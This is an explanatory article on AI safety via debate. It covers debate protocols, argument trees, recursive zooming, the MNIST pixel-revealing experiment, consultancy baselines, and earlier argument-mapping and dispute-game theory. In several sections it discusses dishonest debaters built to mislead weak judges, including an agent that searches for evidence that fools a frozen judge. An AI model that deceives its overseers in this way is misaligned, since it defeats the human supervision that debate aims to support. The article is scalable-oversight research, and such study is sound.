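# Argument trees, recursive zooming and verified evidence in AI debate protocols

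## What a debate protocol fixes and what the judge sees

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads their arguments and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. A debater earns reward when the judge picks its answer, so over many debates it learns to argue in whatever way wins.

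Developers already train AI systems on human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards those rated highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones will train a system to sound truthful, whether or not it is. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, read by someone who does not understand the science. Scalable oversight is the general problem of how a weaker supervisor can give useful feedback to a stronger system.

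A second expert might help because a lone expert can leave out an inconvenient paragraph or a failed trial, and a lay supervisor has no way of knowing that it exists. An opponent who knows the same material and gains if the first expert loses has a reason to point out the omission. The supervisor then only has to recognise a flaw, which is easier than finding one. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

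Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge can't check the truth independently and can reward only what persuades. If a debater can make a false claim in one sentence and its opponent needs three pages to expose it, then under a one-page limit the false claim survives, the judge rewards it, and training produces better liars. If exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it, a debater who lies can expect to lose, and the true answer becomes the best one to defend. Which situation holds depends on the question, the judge and the rules. After a few informal trials with human experts, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) reported that the structure of the debate "matters a great deal".

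The theoretical paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol as the rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments.

### From question to verdict

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version, in which two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. The answers can be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the transcript, meaning everything from the debate that the protocol lets the judge see, and names a winner under an instruction such as choosing whoever said "the most useful true thing". The debate is zero-sum. After training, users need only the answer, so the debaters can stop once they have stated their answers.

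Experimenters usually choose a question whose correct answer they know, then assign one debater to defend that answer and the other to defend an incorrect one. The literature calls them the honest and dishonest debaters, but these labels refer only to the answers they are assigned. Without assigned answers, both debaters might defend the truth, and the experimenter would not learn how well debaters can defend a false answer. If the honest debater beats every dishonest opponent the experimenter can find, that is evidence that honesty is the winning strategy and that training would lead debaters to it.

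### The argument tree

An argument tree contains all the claims, supports and objections that bear on a question, arranged so that each hangs from the claim it concerns. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* illustrates this with a choice of holiday. Part of the tree looks like this:

- Claim: Bali is a better destination than Alaska.
  - Objection: your passport will not arrive in time.
    - Reply: the expedited service takes only two weeks.
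  - Objection: Bali is too hot.
    - Reply: you prefer too hot to too cold.
      - Objection: Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer.
        - Reply: it is January.
  - Objection: you hate jet lag.
    - Reply: medication can help.

A judge who sees this whole tree has to read nine statements and work out what they imply together, while a judge who sees only the path through the passport objection reads three. The gap widens quickly as trees grow. If every statement drew three replies, a tree four levels deep would have 81 endpoints, but each path would take only four steps.

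The short path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if skilled debaters chose it. The debater arguing against Bali could have raised the heat or the jet lag but raised the passport instead. If that debater is good at predicting which objections succeed, the passport objection's failure suggests that the others would have failed too. It wouldn't suggest this if the debater were careless, because they may have missed a better objection.

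In some protocols, the rules determine the debate's path by recursion, or zooming in. One disputed subclaim, a claim that a debater offered in support of a larger one, becomes the subject of the next round, and the outcome of that round settles the whole debate.

### The rules a designer has to set

The scope of the debate determines what the judge rules on. If the debate covers the whole question, the judge weighs everything the debaters raise. If it zooms in, the judge rules on a single subclaim, and the protocol treats that ruling as an answer to the original question. In that case, the designer must also specify who picks the subclaim and set a depth limit, the maximum number of times the debate may narrow.

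Debaters can take turns sequentially or simultaneously. In sequential turns, one debater reads the other's statement and then replies, so they engage directly, but whoever speaks last may have an advantage. In simultaneous turns, neither debater sees the other's current statement while writing, and rebuttals wait for the next round. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used simultaneous turns throughout. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran between people, only the opening statements were simultaneous. Because dishonest debaters often took longer to write, the judge saw neither speech until both debaters had submitted theirs.

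A protocol can fix the number of rounds in advance or let the judge decide when to stop. It also determines whether the judge may speak. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, in which a lay judge with little chance to interact misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake, and lost. In the next debate, the experimenters let a judge ask questions throughout.

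Length limits keep a debate meaningful because without them, as Michael and colleagues note, the debaters could end up revealing the entire source text, and the judge would know as much as they do. Limits also guard against a bias that Khan and colleagues found in AI judges, which favoured longer arguments even when they were worse.

An experimenter can assign the debaters' sides or let them defend the answers they would give anyway. Irving and colleagues wanted free choice in the eventual scheme, so that no debater would have to lie, but assigned sides in their experiments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the second debater can agree with the first. A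 designer can also require precommitment, which means each debater states its answer before the argument starts and cannot change it afterwards.

Finally, the judge needs some evidence that can be trusted. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the judge never sees the coin. Debates about a text usually rely on verified quotes, which are passages that software has matched to the source and marked as genuine. The mark shows only that the wording is accurate, so the judge must still decide whether the passage supports the debater's claim.

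### Consultancy and the hidden-passage task

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison without an opposing debater, to measure what that debater contributes. The judge questions a single expert, the consultant, whom the experimenter has told to defend the correct answer half the time and an incorrect answer the other half. They gave the consultant twice a debater's length allowance, so that the judge received the same amount of argument per round under either protocol. They describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person who cannot check the answer rates a system that may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the familiar case of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

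Unlike ordinary assistants, however, consultants are instructed to be wrong half the time, and Kenton and colleagues warn that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. A judge who always sides with the consultant will be right in exactly 50 percent of cases. So will a judge who sides with the consultant 90 percent of the time, regardless of whether the consultant is telling the truth (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in the experiments of Khan and colleagues sided with the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore be partly due to a gullible judge. Some studies also compare debate with a judge who answers without help or reads the source text directly.

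Most of the experiments use a hidden-passage task. Each question tests reading comprehension of a long text. The debaters can read the text, but the judge sees only the question, the candidate answers and whatever the debaters reveal.

Hiding a text from the judge is a substitute for the situation debate is meant for, in which the debaters are more capable than the judge. That situation is hard to stage, because Irving and colleagues had few AI systems that surpassed people at anything relevant. They proposed replacing a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more". Also, if a system understood a question better than every human, no one could say whether the judge had reached the right verdict. Hiding the text creates a gap between the debaters and the judge while leaving the experimenter with the answer key. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge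 Accuracy* (2024) acknowledges that both the capability gap and the dishonesty in its debates are artificial. The gap comes from hiding the story, and the dishonesty comes from making the models argue for the right answer exactly half the time.

Fiction works well because the judge cannot rely on general knowledge. In 91 percent of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge began with a probability between 45 and 55 percent for each answer. Khan and colleagues found that other material worked less well. A judge who already knew as much as the debaters could disregard the transcript, and AI debaters defending a false answer on a general-knowledge or mathematics test would often concede. A long story contains quotations that can make a wrong answer look plausible. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between debaters and judge should ideally also come from differences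 in reasoning and other skills.

### Judge accuracy and judge burden

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. With two candidate answers, guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy depends on the rules, the debaters and the judge, so it can change when only the judge changes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which included 507 human participants, reports that debate helped people revise mistaken beliefs. With weaker language models as judges, debate brought no comparable gains in most settings and sometimes lowered accuracy.

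The measure also becomes less reliable when debaters choose their own sides. If most of the proposed answers are correct, a judge who approves everything will look accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1 instead, which gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying incorrect ones.

Judge burden is the reading, time and skill that a protocol demands of the judge. High accuracy is easy to achieve if this burden is ignored, since a judge who reads the entire hidden story will usually do well without a debate. Michael and colleagues account for the judge's time by deducting 0.05 points from the judge's score for every additional round. Skill is harder to account for. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate corrects a judge's biases and below which it amplifies them. If so, a protocol that works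 only with exceptional judges has a high judge burden even if its transcripts are short.

Every rule on the designer's list thus affects both the honest debater's chances and the judge's workload, and improving one can worsen the other. A larger word allowance gives the honest debater room for the decisive passage, but it also gives the dishonest debater as much room for distraction and the judge more to read. With zooming, the judge can skip most of the argument tree, but the honest debater benefits only if the debate narrows to the place where the error is. Some rules add to the judge's work with no visible benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds from their debates, they measured no change in the judge's performance.

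## The 2018 proposal: one path through the tree of arguments

In the protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the two debaters follow one line of claims and counterclaims to its end. They leave the rest of the argument tree unstated, so the judge has very little to read.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

In the holiday example, suppose the first debater answers Alaska and the second answers Bali. If the judge could rank any two destinations correctly, the debate could stop here, without the judge ever seeing the full list. If the first debater didn't name the best place, an opponent could win by naming a better one, so training would push the first debater to name the best.

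The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, away from it after the passport objection, and back again after the reply about expedited service. Real judges overlook things, so the judge may have felt sure at each stage and been wrong. This makes its confidence a poor signal for when to stop. Irving and colleagues would have the debate continue until one debater resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

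Suppose the Alaska debater had proposed Hawaii instead of raising the passport problem. It should lose, even if Hawaii is better than both other places, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska, the debater has no reply to it, and it could have opened with Hawaii. Changing your answer like this is sensible in a conversation between people, but in a debate the judge would have to follow each new line, and the debate would branch again. The rule is harsh on a debater that is still learning, but Irving and colleagues are interested in the end of training, when both sides already use the best arguments they have.

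For the same reason, a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points. A debater that gives five reasons is committed to all five, so the opponent can win by refuting the weakest. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered. If AI debaters had to answer everything, the transcript would have to cover the whole tree. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find the rule unintuitive. When a debater makes one moving point and one misleading point, and the opponent exposes the misleading one, the judge may still believe the moving one. They suggest telling judges explicitly how to rule in such cases.

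The 2018 proposal compares debate to the board game Go. The right opening move depends on a tree of continuations too large for anyone to examine. But an amateur who watches two professionals play one game can count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player. The amateur doesn't need to understand the moves, because each player had a strong incentive to exploit the other's mistakes.

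Some questions will still be unsettled when the debaters reach their limit. For these, a debater may answer that the question is too hard to resolve in, say, 100 statements, but must defend this answer like any other. The opponent wins by resolving the question within the limit. Judges have to strike a balance in how readily they accept this answer, since debate is useless if a debater can always win by arguing that nobody knows.

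### Halving a long computation

Irving and colleagues turn a long calculation into a shallow tree, even though each step depends on the one before. A debater states the result at the midpoint, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute.

Suppose a calculation starts at 1 and adds 3 eight times. The correct result is 25, but a dishonest debater claims 26. It must also state the value after four steps, and gives 13, which is correct. The opponent accepts the first half and disputes the second. The dishonest debater must then state the value after six steps and says 20, but the correct value is 19. The opponent disputes the steps from four to six. The dishonest debater says the value after five steps is 16, which is correct, so the error must be in the sixth step. The judge checks only whether 16 plus 3 is 20.

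Eight steps took three choices, and each doubling of the length adds one more. A computation of 1,024 steps needs ten choices of which half to dispute, and one of about a million steps needs twenty. The judge still checks only one step at the end. Irving and colleagues use the same method to debate how many prime numbers lie below a given limit. They also describe debate in terms of complexity theory, though only as an analogy. A judge with polynomial time (time that grows manageably with the length of the question) can use optimal debate to decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same judge can decide only the smaller class NP by checking one unopposed answer.

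This procedure reduces only the judge's work. To choose the right half, the opponent must know where the error is, which may require running the entire computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identify this as a limitation of the original framework, which assumed that an honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater can succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many.

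Halving also fails for processes that involve chance. If a dishonest debater claims that 1,024 coin tosses all came up heads, the whole sequence is extremely unlikely, but each toss is plausible, so the opponent has no single step to dispute. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover random processes.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

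In 2018, language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six, and the judge saw only those pixels. Neither program could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose pixels that misled the judge.

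The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels. It identified 48.2 percent of the digits from four such pixels and 59.4 percent from six. They kept it frozen during the games. Training it then would have required the correct labels, which a supervisor in a real debate wouldn't have.

The players had no training. They chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many continuations of a game and favours moves that lead to good results. Each player ran 10,000 trial continuations per move and could consult the judge on every one. Irving and colleagues meant this to approximate the limit of very strong debaters.

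Irving and colleagues ran the game with and without precommitment. With precommitment, each player declared a digit at the start, and the judge compared only its scores for those two digits. Without precommitment, the judge picked the likeliest of all ten digits, and the dishonest player won if that digit was wrong. To find the best possible lie under precommitment, they played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any lie won. In each game, the honest player knew which lie it faced.

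| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Dishonest player | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Dishonest player | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player wins when the judge picks the correct digit, so its win rate can be compared with the judge's accuracy on random pixels. With precommitment, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent on four pixels and from 59.4 to 88.9 percent on six. Without it, accuracy reached only 59.7 and 74.4 percent. For the precommitment figures, Irving and colleagues averaged three games per lie to correct for noise in the search, because taking the best of nine noisy lies favours the dishonest player. Without averaging, the honest player won 83.8 percent of the time with four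 pixels and 87.7 percent with six.

Precommitment stops the dishonest player from changing its lie during the game, just as a debater should lose for switching from Alaska to Hawaii. Without it, a dishonest player can hint at an 8, see which pixels the honest player reveals, and settle for a 3 if that now looks more plausible. The honest player has to guard against nine possible lies with two or three pixels. Once its opponent has named a digit, it can use all its pixels to show features that rule that digit out. In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues show a game in which the image is a 5 and the dishonest player claims a 6. The dishonest player traces the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest player reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

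Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was their rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels, which kept an honest player from showing the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

### What the opponent contributed

The gains over random pixels don't show how much having an opponent helped. One expert choosing pixels alone might have done as well. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later reworking of the experiment, adds this comparison. The judge saw four of the 36 cells in each image. In this version of consultancy, a single agent chose the digit it could most easily convince the judge to accept, along with the four cells to support it, whereas the experimenter usually assigns the consultant a side.

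On MNIST, with a frozen judge, the lone agent settled on the correct digit for 90.4 percent of images and the first debater did so for about 95.3 percent. The gap was much larger on a version of MNIST altered to remove simple statistical clues, with about 72 percent for the lone agent and 93 percent for the first debater. This judge had not taught a strong lone agent to be honest, and the agent searched for the rare sets of cells that fooled the judge. An opponent who controlled half the cells could block most of those attempts.

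However, the experimenters got nearly the same protection without agents by averaging the judge's assessments over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, which gave 93.5 percent on ordinary MNIST and 94.7 percent on the altered version. They also trained judges on the games, so that the judges could adapt to how the players chose cells. When these judges could see which digit the agent claimed, consultancy reached 94.4 percent on MNIST, and no form of debate did better. The original result therefore supports the modest claim that an opponent protects a judge with exploitable weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that debate extends what a well-prepared judge can do, though the experimenters do not rule out a larger benefit in other settings.

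Their work also exposes a weakness in precommitment. In one test, the experimenters let both debaters give the same answer, as Irving and colleagues intended for the eventual scheme. The second debater often declared the same digit as the first, and neither then had any reason to reveal informative cells. Judges who saw only the revealed cells identified about 58 percent of the digits, slightly fewer than with cells chosen at random. The proposed fix is to let the second debater declare its answer only after all the cells are visible.

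The pixel game did not test zooming either. Its six pixels form one path through the tree of possible games, but the judge evaluated all six together and never had to settle a large question by deciding a small part of it.

### The advantage of moving second

The honest player did better when its opponent moved first. Without precommitment, the difference was 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 with six. Precommitment cut it to about three points in both cases.

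Irving and colleagues explain the direction of the effect with a strategy-stealing argument. Suppose a player has a plan that guarantees a win when it moves first. It can use the same plan when it moves second by choosing as if the pixel its opponent has just revealed were still hidden. The plan still works because the judge sees the final set of pixels but not their order. Moving second therefore can't be worse, and it may be better because the player can use the extra information.

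Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, derive the same advantage in a simplified model where debaters take turns revealing true facts. One debater wants to raise the judge's final estimate and the other wants to lower it. If *f(x, y)* is the estimate after the first debater reveals *x* and the second reveals *y*, then

max over *x* of min over *y* of *f(x, y)* ≤ min over *y* of max over *x* of *f(x, y)*.

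On the left, the debater who wants a high estimate commits to *x* before its opponent chooses. On the right, it chooses after seeing *y*, and the estimate is at least as high. When chance decides who starts, any answer between these two values is equally good for a debater to defend. A large order effect therefore gives both debaters room to answer inaccurately, as well as favouring one of them.

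Neither argument fixes the size of the effect in a spoken debate, where the first statement might also frame the question for the judge. Irving and colleagues allow that the first mover could have either an advantage or a disadvantage, and point out that designers can measure it. They suggest these remedies:

- **Simultaneous moves.** These remove the asymmetry but may make the game noisier and harder to learn.
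- **Two games.** The debaters argue the question twice and swap places, and the judge decides who did better overall. The judge has twice as much to read.
- **Komi.** In Go, the second player receives 6.5 extra points to make up for moving later. A debate could use a similar handicap if judges gave graded scores, but it is unclear how to ask people for such scores.

"AI safety via debate" also proposes asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the judge still switches sides after every statement near the end, the debate has not converged, and the last speaker may be winning only because they spoke last.

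### One pixel of a cat or a dog

For human players, Irving and colleagues built a website with a richer version of the game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees a blank canvas. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are. Each may also reveal one pixel per debate, which the website guarantees is genuine.

Although one pixel is almost no evidence, the right to reveal one lets the players establish the colours of many without revealing any. If a player falsely claims that a certain pixel is green, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who leaves the claim unchallenged is in effect conceding it. Irving and colleagues conclude that the real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

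In the proposal's example, the honest player says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The dishonest player accepts the colour but says the picture shows a dog in the grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. The dishonest player has to invent colours for the surrounding area. Eventually the two disagree about a particular pixel, and the honest player wins by revealing it.

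The concession rule depends on the players reaching a disagreement that a pixel's colour can settle. Revealing a pixel shows its colour but not what it depicts. If the players agreed on every colour in the picture and disagreed only about whether it showed fur or grass, neither could settle the dispute by revealing a pixel.

Staff at OpenAI played the game informally, and Irving and colleagues reported that the honest player tended to win, though they published no win rates. The staff usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask questions, because inventing a consistent false picture takes more effort than describing a real one. Irving and colleagues also suggested replacing the photograph with a Wikipedia page and the pixel with a single word, which would bring the game closer to the hidden-passage tasks that later experimenters used.

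### Judges who see fragments, and evidence that adds up

A debate can narrow to a single step that the judge still can't check. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The other answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until the dispute comes down to one inference, which may still contain unfamiliar terms. A judge with some mathematical training can often see that a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what the terms mean. The objecting debater can't keep rejecting premises, because by saying where the first mistake was, it accepted the steps before it. Whether people can make this kind of judgment reliably, or would miss a flaw hidden in the wording, was an open question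 in 2018.

Long debates raise a similar problem. In a debate of 100 statements, a judge might understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory this is enough, just as an amateur can referee Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the score at the end. But Irving and colleagues think people limited to a few statements at a time may judge less well.

The single path fits least well where an answer rests on many pieces of evidence together. Irving and colleagues proposed that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the parts simply add up, because a wrong total must contain at least one wrong item and the debate can zoom in on it. But not all evidence adds up this way. Two witness statements may each be convincing, but the second adds little if one witness copied the other. A challenge to either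 statement alone would fail, even though a summary that counts both in full overstates the case.

Refuting one point is also an unfair test when a strong argument consists of many weak ones, since each is easy to attack. Irving and colleagues would require debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. They note that people often judge probabilistic arguments badly and that only experiments can show whether this approach works. Disputing even a simple average, such as the mean of 1,024 measurements, would require the debaters to split the data in half ten times and the judge to understand what each subset contained.

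Kovařík and Carey show that a debate's accuracy can depend heavily on its length limit. In their model, each debater reveals one true fact per round. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, an honest debater can reveal all of them on its own, whatever its opponent does, and the judge reaches the truth. If it depends on more facts, the judge's error can be very large, even though neither debater says anything false.

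## Argument maps and dispute games before AI debate

Lawyers and philosophers drew arguments as trees and graphs long before anyone proposed using debate to supervise AI. Most of them wanted to help people see a whole argument at once. Logicians later worked out exactly when a claim survives every objection to it, and turned that question into a two-player game.

### Wigmore's evidence charts

In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting all the evidence in a trial. In *Wigmore's Chart Method*, Goodwin (2000) explains the symbols. Squares stand for testimony and circles for most other facts, and arrows run upwards from the evidence to the conclusions it supports. Triangles at the side stand for objections that explain the evidence away and for answers to those objections.

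One of Wigmore's charts covers the trial of Umilian for the murder of Jedrusik. It supports the claim that Umilian wanted revenge with the fact that Jedrusik had falsely accused him of planning bigamy and tried to prevent his marriage. On one side of the chart is the objection that the wedding went ahead, so Umilian's anger should have faded. On the other is the reply that the two men still met every day.

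Wigmore judged an inference by the objections it could survive. Goodwin illustrates this with a case adapted from the Roman teacher Quintilian, in which an accuser concludes from the blood on a man's cloak that he took part in a stabbing. Few people could say how often a bloody cloak means a stabbing, but people can list other explanations, such as a nosebleed or a sacrificed chicken, and look for evidence that rules each one out. In AI debate, the opponent's job is to find these explanations.

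Wigmore wanted every piece of evidence on the chart, so the charts could become enormous. Goodwin mentions a student's chart that was 37 feet long and another with 613 numbered propositions. Wigmore had no rule for deciding what to leave out, whereas in the 2018 debate proposal the judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters choose to dispute.

The charts work badly when a single rival story explains all the evidence. If another man committed the murder and framed the accused, his plot explains away each piece of testimony, so the chart has to repeat the plot beside every piece. Zooming in on one witness's statement could cause a similar problem, because a conspiracy may look far-fetched as an explanation of that statement but much more plausible as an explanation of all the testimony.

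Wigmore's charts made a juror's reasoning visible, but he did not claim that they could show what the juror should believe. Leclerc, Verges and Vial (2022) note that biased judgement is still difficult to avoid with graphical methods.

### Toulmin's model

Wigmore usually left out the general rule that connects a piece of evidence to a conclusion. He thought stating the rule merely moved the court's attention to whether the rule was sound. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made this rule a separate part of his 1958 model.

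In *The Uses of Argument*, Toulmin starts with a claim, such as that Harry is a British subject, and the data behind it, such as that Harry was born in Bermuda. A challenger may accept the data and still ask how they lead to the claim. The answer is a warrant, in this case that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the model's other three parts. Backing is the reason the warrant holds, here the nationality laws. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strong the conclusion is, and a rebuttal is an exception, such as Harry's parents being aliens.

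In these terms, a verified quote in an AI debate settles only the data, and the judge still has to assess the warrant.

Toulmin also describes something close to recursion. If a challenger disputes the data, the speaker answers the objection in a preliminary argument and then returns to the original one. A debate that zooms in doesn't return to the original argument. If the debaters narrow the question to whether Harry was born in Bermuda, the judge's ruling on his birthplace also decides the dispute over his nationality, even if the mistake was in the warrant.

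### Mapping software and its effect on reasoning

*Exploring the Effects of Argument Map-Supported Online Group Debate Activities* cites the difficulty of editing large maps on paper as a reason to draw them on computers. On Kialo, a public debate website, users attach pros and cons to a thesis, then more pros and cons to those. MindMup, another mapping program, also distinguishes claims that support a conclusion only together from reasons that support it independently. Refuting one claim in a joint reason defeats that reason but leaves any independent reasons intact.

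In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied whether learning to make such maps improves reasoning. Over five years, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. They spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received detailed feedback. At the start and end of the semester, these students and 56 others took logical reasoning tests from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

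The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, and the comparison group 0.48 more. The effect size was 0.71 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar group had started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for this reduced its advantage to 1.5 questions. In a separate comparison, a grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar scored 15 of their essays and 44 from a philosophy lecture course. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, with a wide interval of 0.26 to 1.48.

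Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the seminar at random, and the comparison group did not receive equally intensive training in analysing arguments without diagrams. The gains may therefore have come from the practice and feedback rather than the diagrams. Other recent studies that used the LSAT questions had found only slight improvements.

The seminar also taught students to make maps, while a debate judge would usually read one someone else had made. When Cullen and colleagues published, they were already running laboratory experiments closer to the judge's task, in which some people saw diagrams of short arguments and others read matching prose descriptions. Until such a comparison favours diagrams, the Princeton results are weak evidence that showing a judge the argument tree would improve the verdict.

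### Dung's framework, worked by hand

A map shows which objections people have raised, but the reader still has to work out which claims survive them. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a formal answer. He ignored what the arguments say and kept only a set of arguments, *AR*, and a record of which ones attack which:

*AF* = (*AR*, *attacks*), where *attacks* ⊆ *AR* × *AR*.

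An argument is acceptable with respect to a set *S* of arguments if, whenever an argument attacks it, a member of *S* attacks the attacker. Dung writes *F*(*S*) for the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to *S*. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which *F*(*S*) = *S*. In a finite graph, you can find it by starting with the empty set and applying *F* until the set stops changing.

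Here is a version of the holiday example with five arguments:

| Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| A: Go to Bali. | B |
| B: Go to Alaska. | A |
| C: Your passport will not arrive in time for Bali. | A |
| D: The expedited service takes only two weeks. | C |
| E: Alaska is too cold in January. | B |

A and B attack each other because you can take only one holiday. The calculation takes three steps:

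1. *F*(∅) = {D, E}. Nothing attacks D or E, so they need no defence.
2. *F*({D, E}) = {A, D, E}. B and C attack A, but E attacks B and D attacks C.
3. *F*({A, D, E}) = {A, D, E}. Nothing changes, so this is the grounded extension.

Bali is therefore acceptable. Without E, the calculation would stop at {D}, because A's only defence against B would be A itself, and an argument can't enter the grounded extension by its own defence alone. Dung gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican and so presumably not one. The two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, so the grounded extension is empty.

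### The dispute game

The same result comes from a game in which a proponent names an argument, and then the opponent and proponent take turns naming an argument that attacks the other's last one. Whoever cannot move loses. Only the opponent may repeat an argument. *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics in Conflict Resolution* (2014) explains that this rule exists because the grounded extension sets the highest burden of proof.

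Suppose the proponent names A, the opponent attacks with C, and the proponent answers with D. Nothing attacks D, so the proponent wins. But this line never deals with B. A winning strategy needs a reply to whatever the opponent might do:

- Proponent: A
  - If the opponent plays B, the proponent plays E.
  - If the opponent plays C, the proponent plays D.

*Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) describes the general form of this tree, which includes every possible attack by the opponent but only one reply to each. Every line ends with an argument by the proponent.

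If we remove E from the graph, the proponent can still win the line from A to C to D, although A is no longer in the grounded extension. The opponent should have played B, because the proponent's only reply to B would then be to repeat A. Someone who saw only the moves A, C and D could not tell whether the graph contained E. The judge in AI debate is in a similar position and has to trust that the opponent chose the best objection.

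In a finite graph, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the first argument is in the grounded extension. If it is, the proponent can always reply with an argument that entered the calculation at an earlier step, until the opponent has no attack left. If it isn't, the opponent can always choose an attack that no member of the grounded extension answers. The proponent must then use arguments from outside the extension, and will eventually run out because it can't repeat them. The opponent may need to repeat an attack to force this.

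A winning strategy can be very long when written out in full. Suppose a dispute has ten layers. In each, the proponent's argument faces two objections, and the proponent answers both with the same argument, which starts the next layer. The graph has only 31 arguments, but the strategy has 1,024 separate lines because it repeats the shared replies. *Strong admissibility revisited* shows that the number of steps in the standard game can grow exponentially in this way.

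Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, avoids this by having the opponent admit which points are settled. The opponent can concede an argument or retract an objection, and must raise any remaining objections before the discussion can end. In the holiday example, the opponent raises the passport, retracts that objection after hearing about the expedited service, and then has to raise Alaska. The discussion covers both branches in ten moves, two for each argument. The 31-argument graph would take 62 moves. In this game, a single win by the proponent proves that the first argument is in the grounded extension.

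A loss proves much less than a win, because the proponent in Caminada's game can lose by repeating an argument when another reply would have won. For example, the proponent loses by answering "Go to Alaska" (B) with "Go to Bali" (A) again instead of with E. To avoid this, the proponent needs to choose replies that the calculation accepts early. It accepts E at the first step and A only at the second, so E is the right reply to B.

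### What AI debate keeps, and what it loses

Debaters in the 2018 proposal also take turns, and each can focus on one weak point in the other's case. In both settings, a player can lose a winnable debate by making a bad reply.

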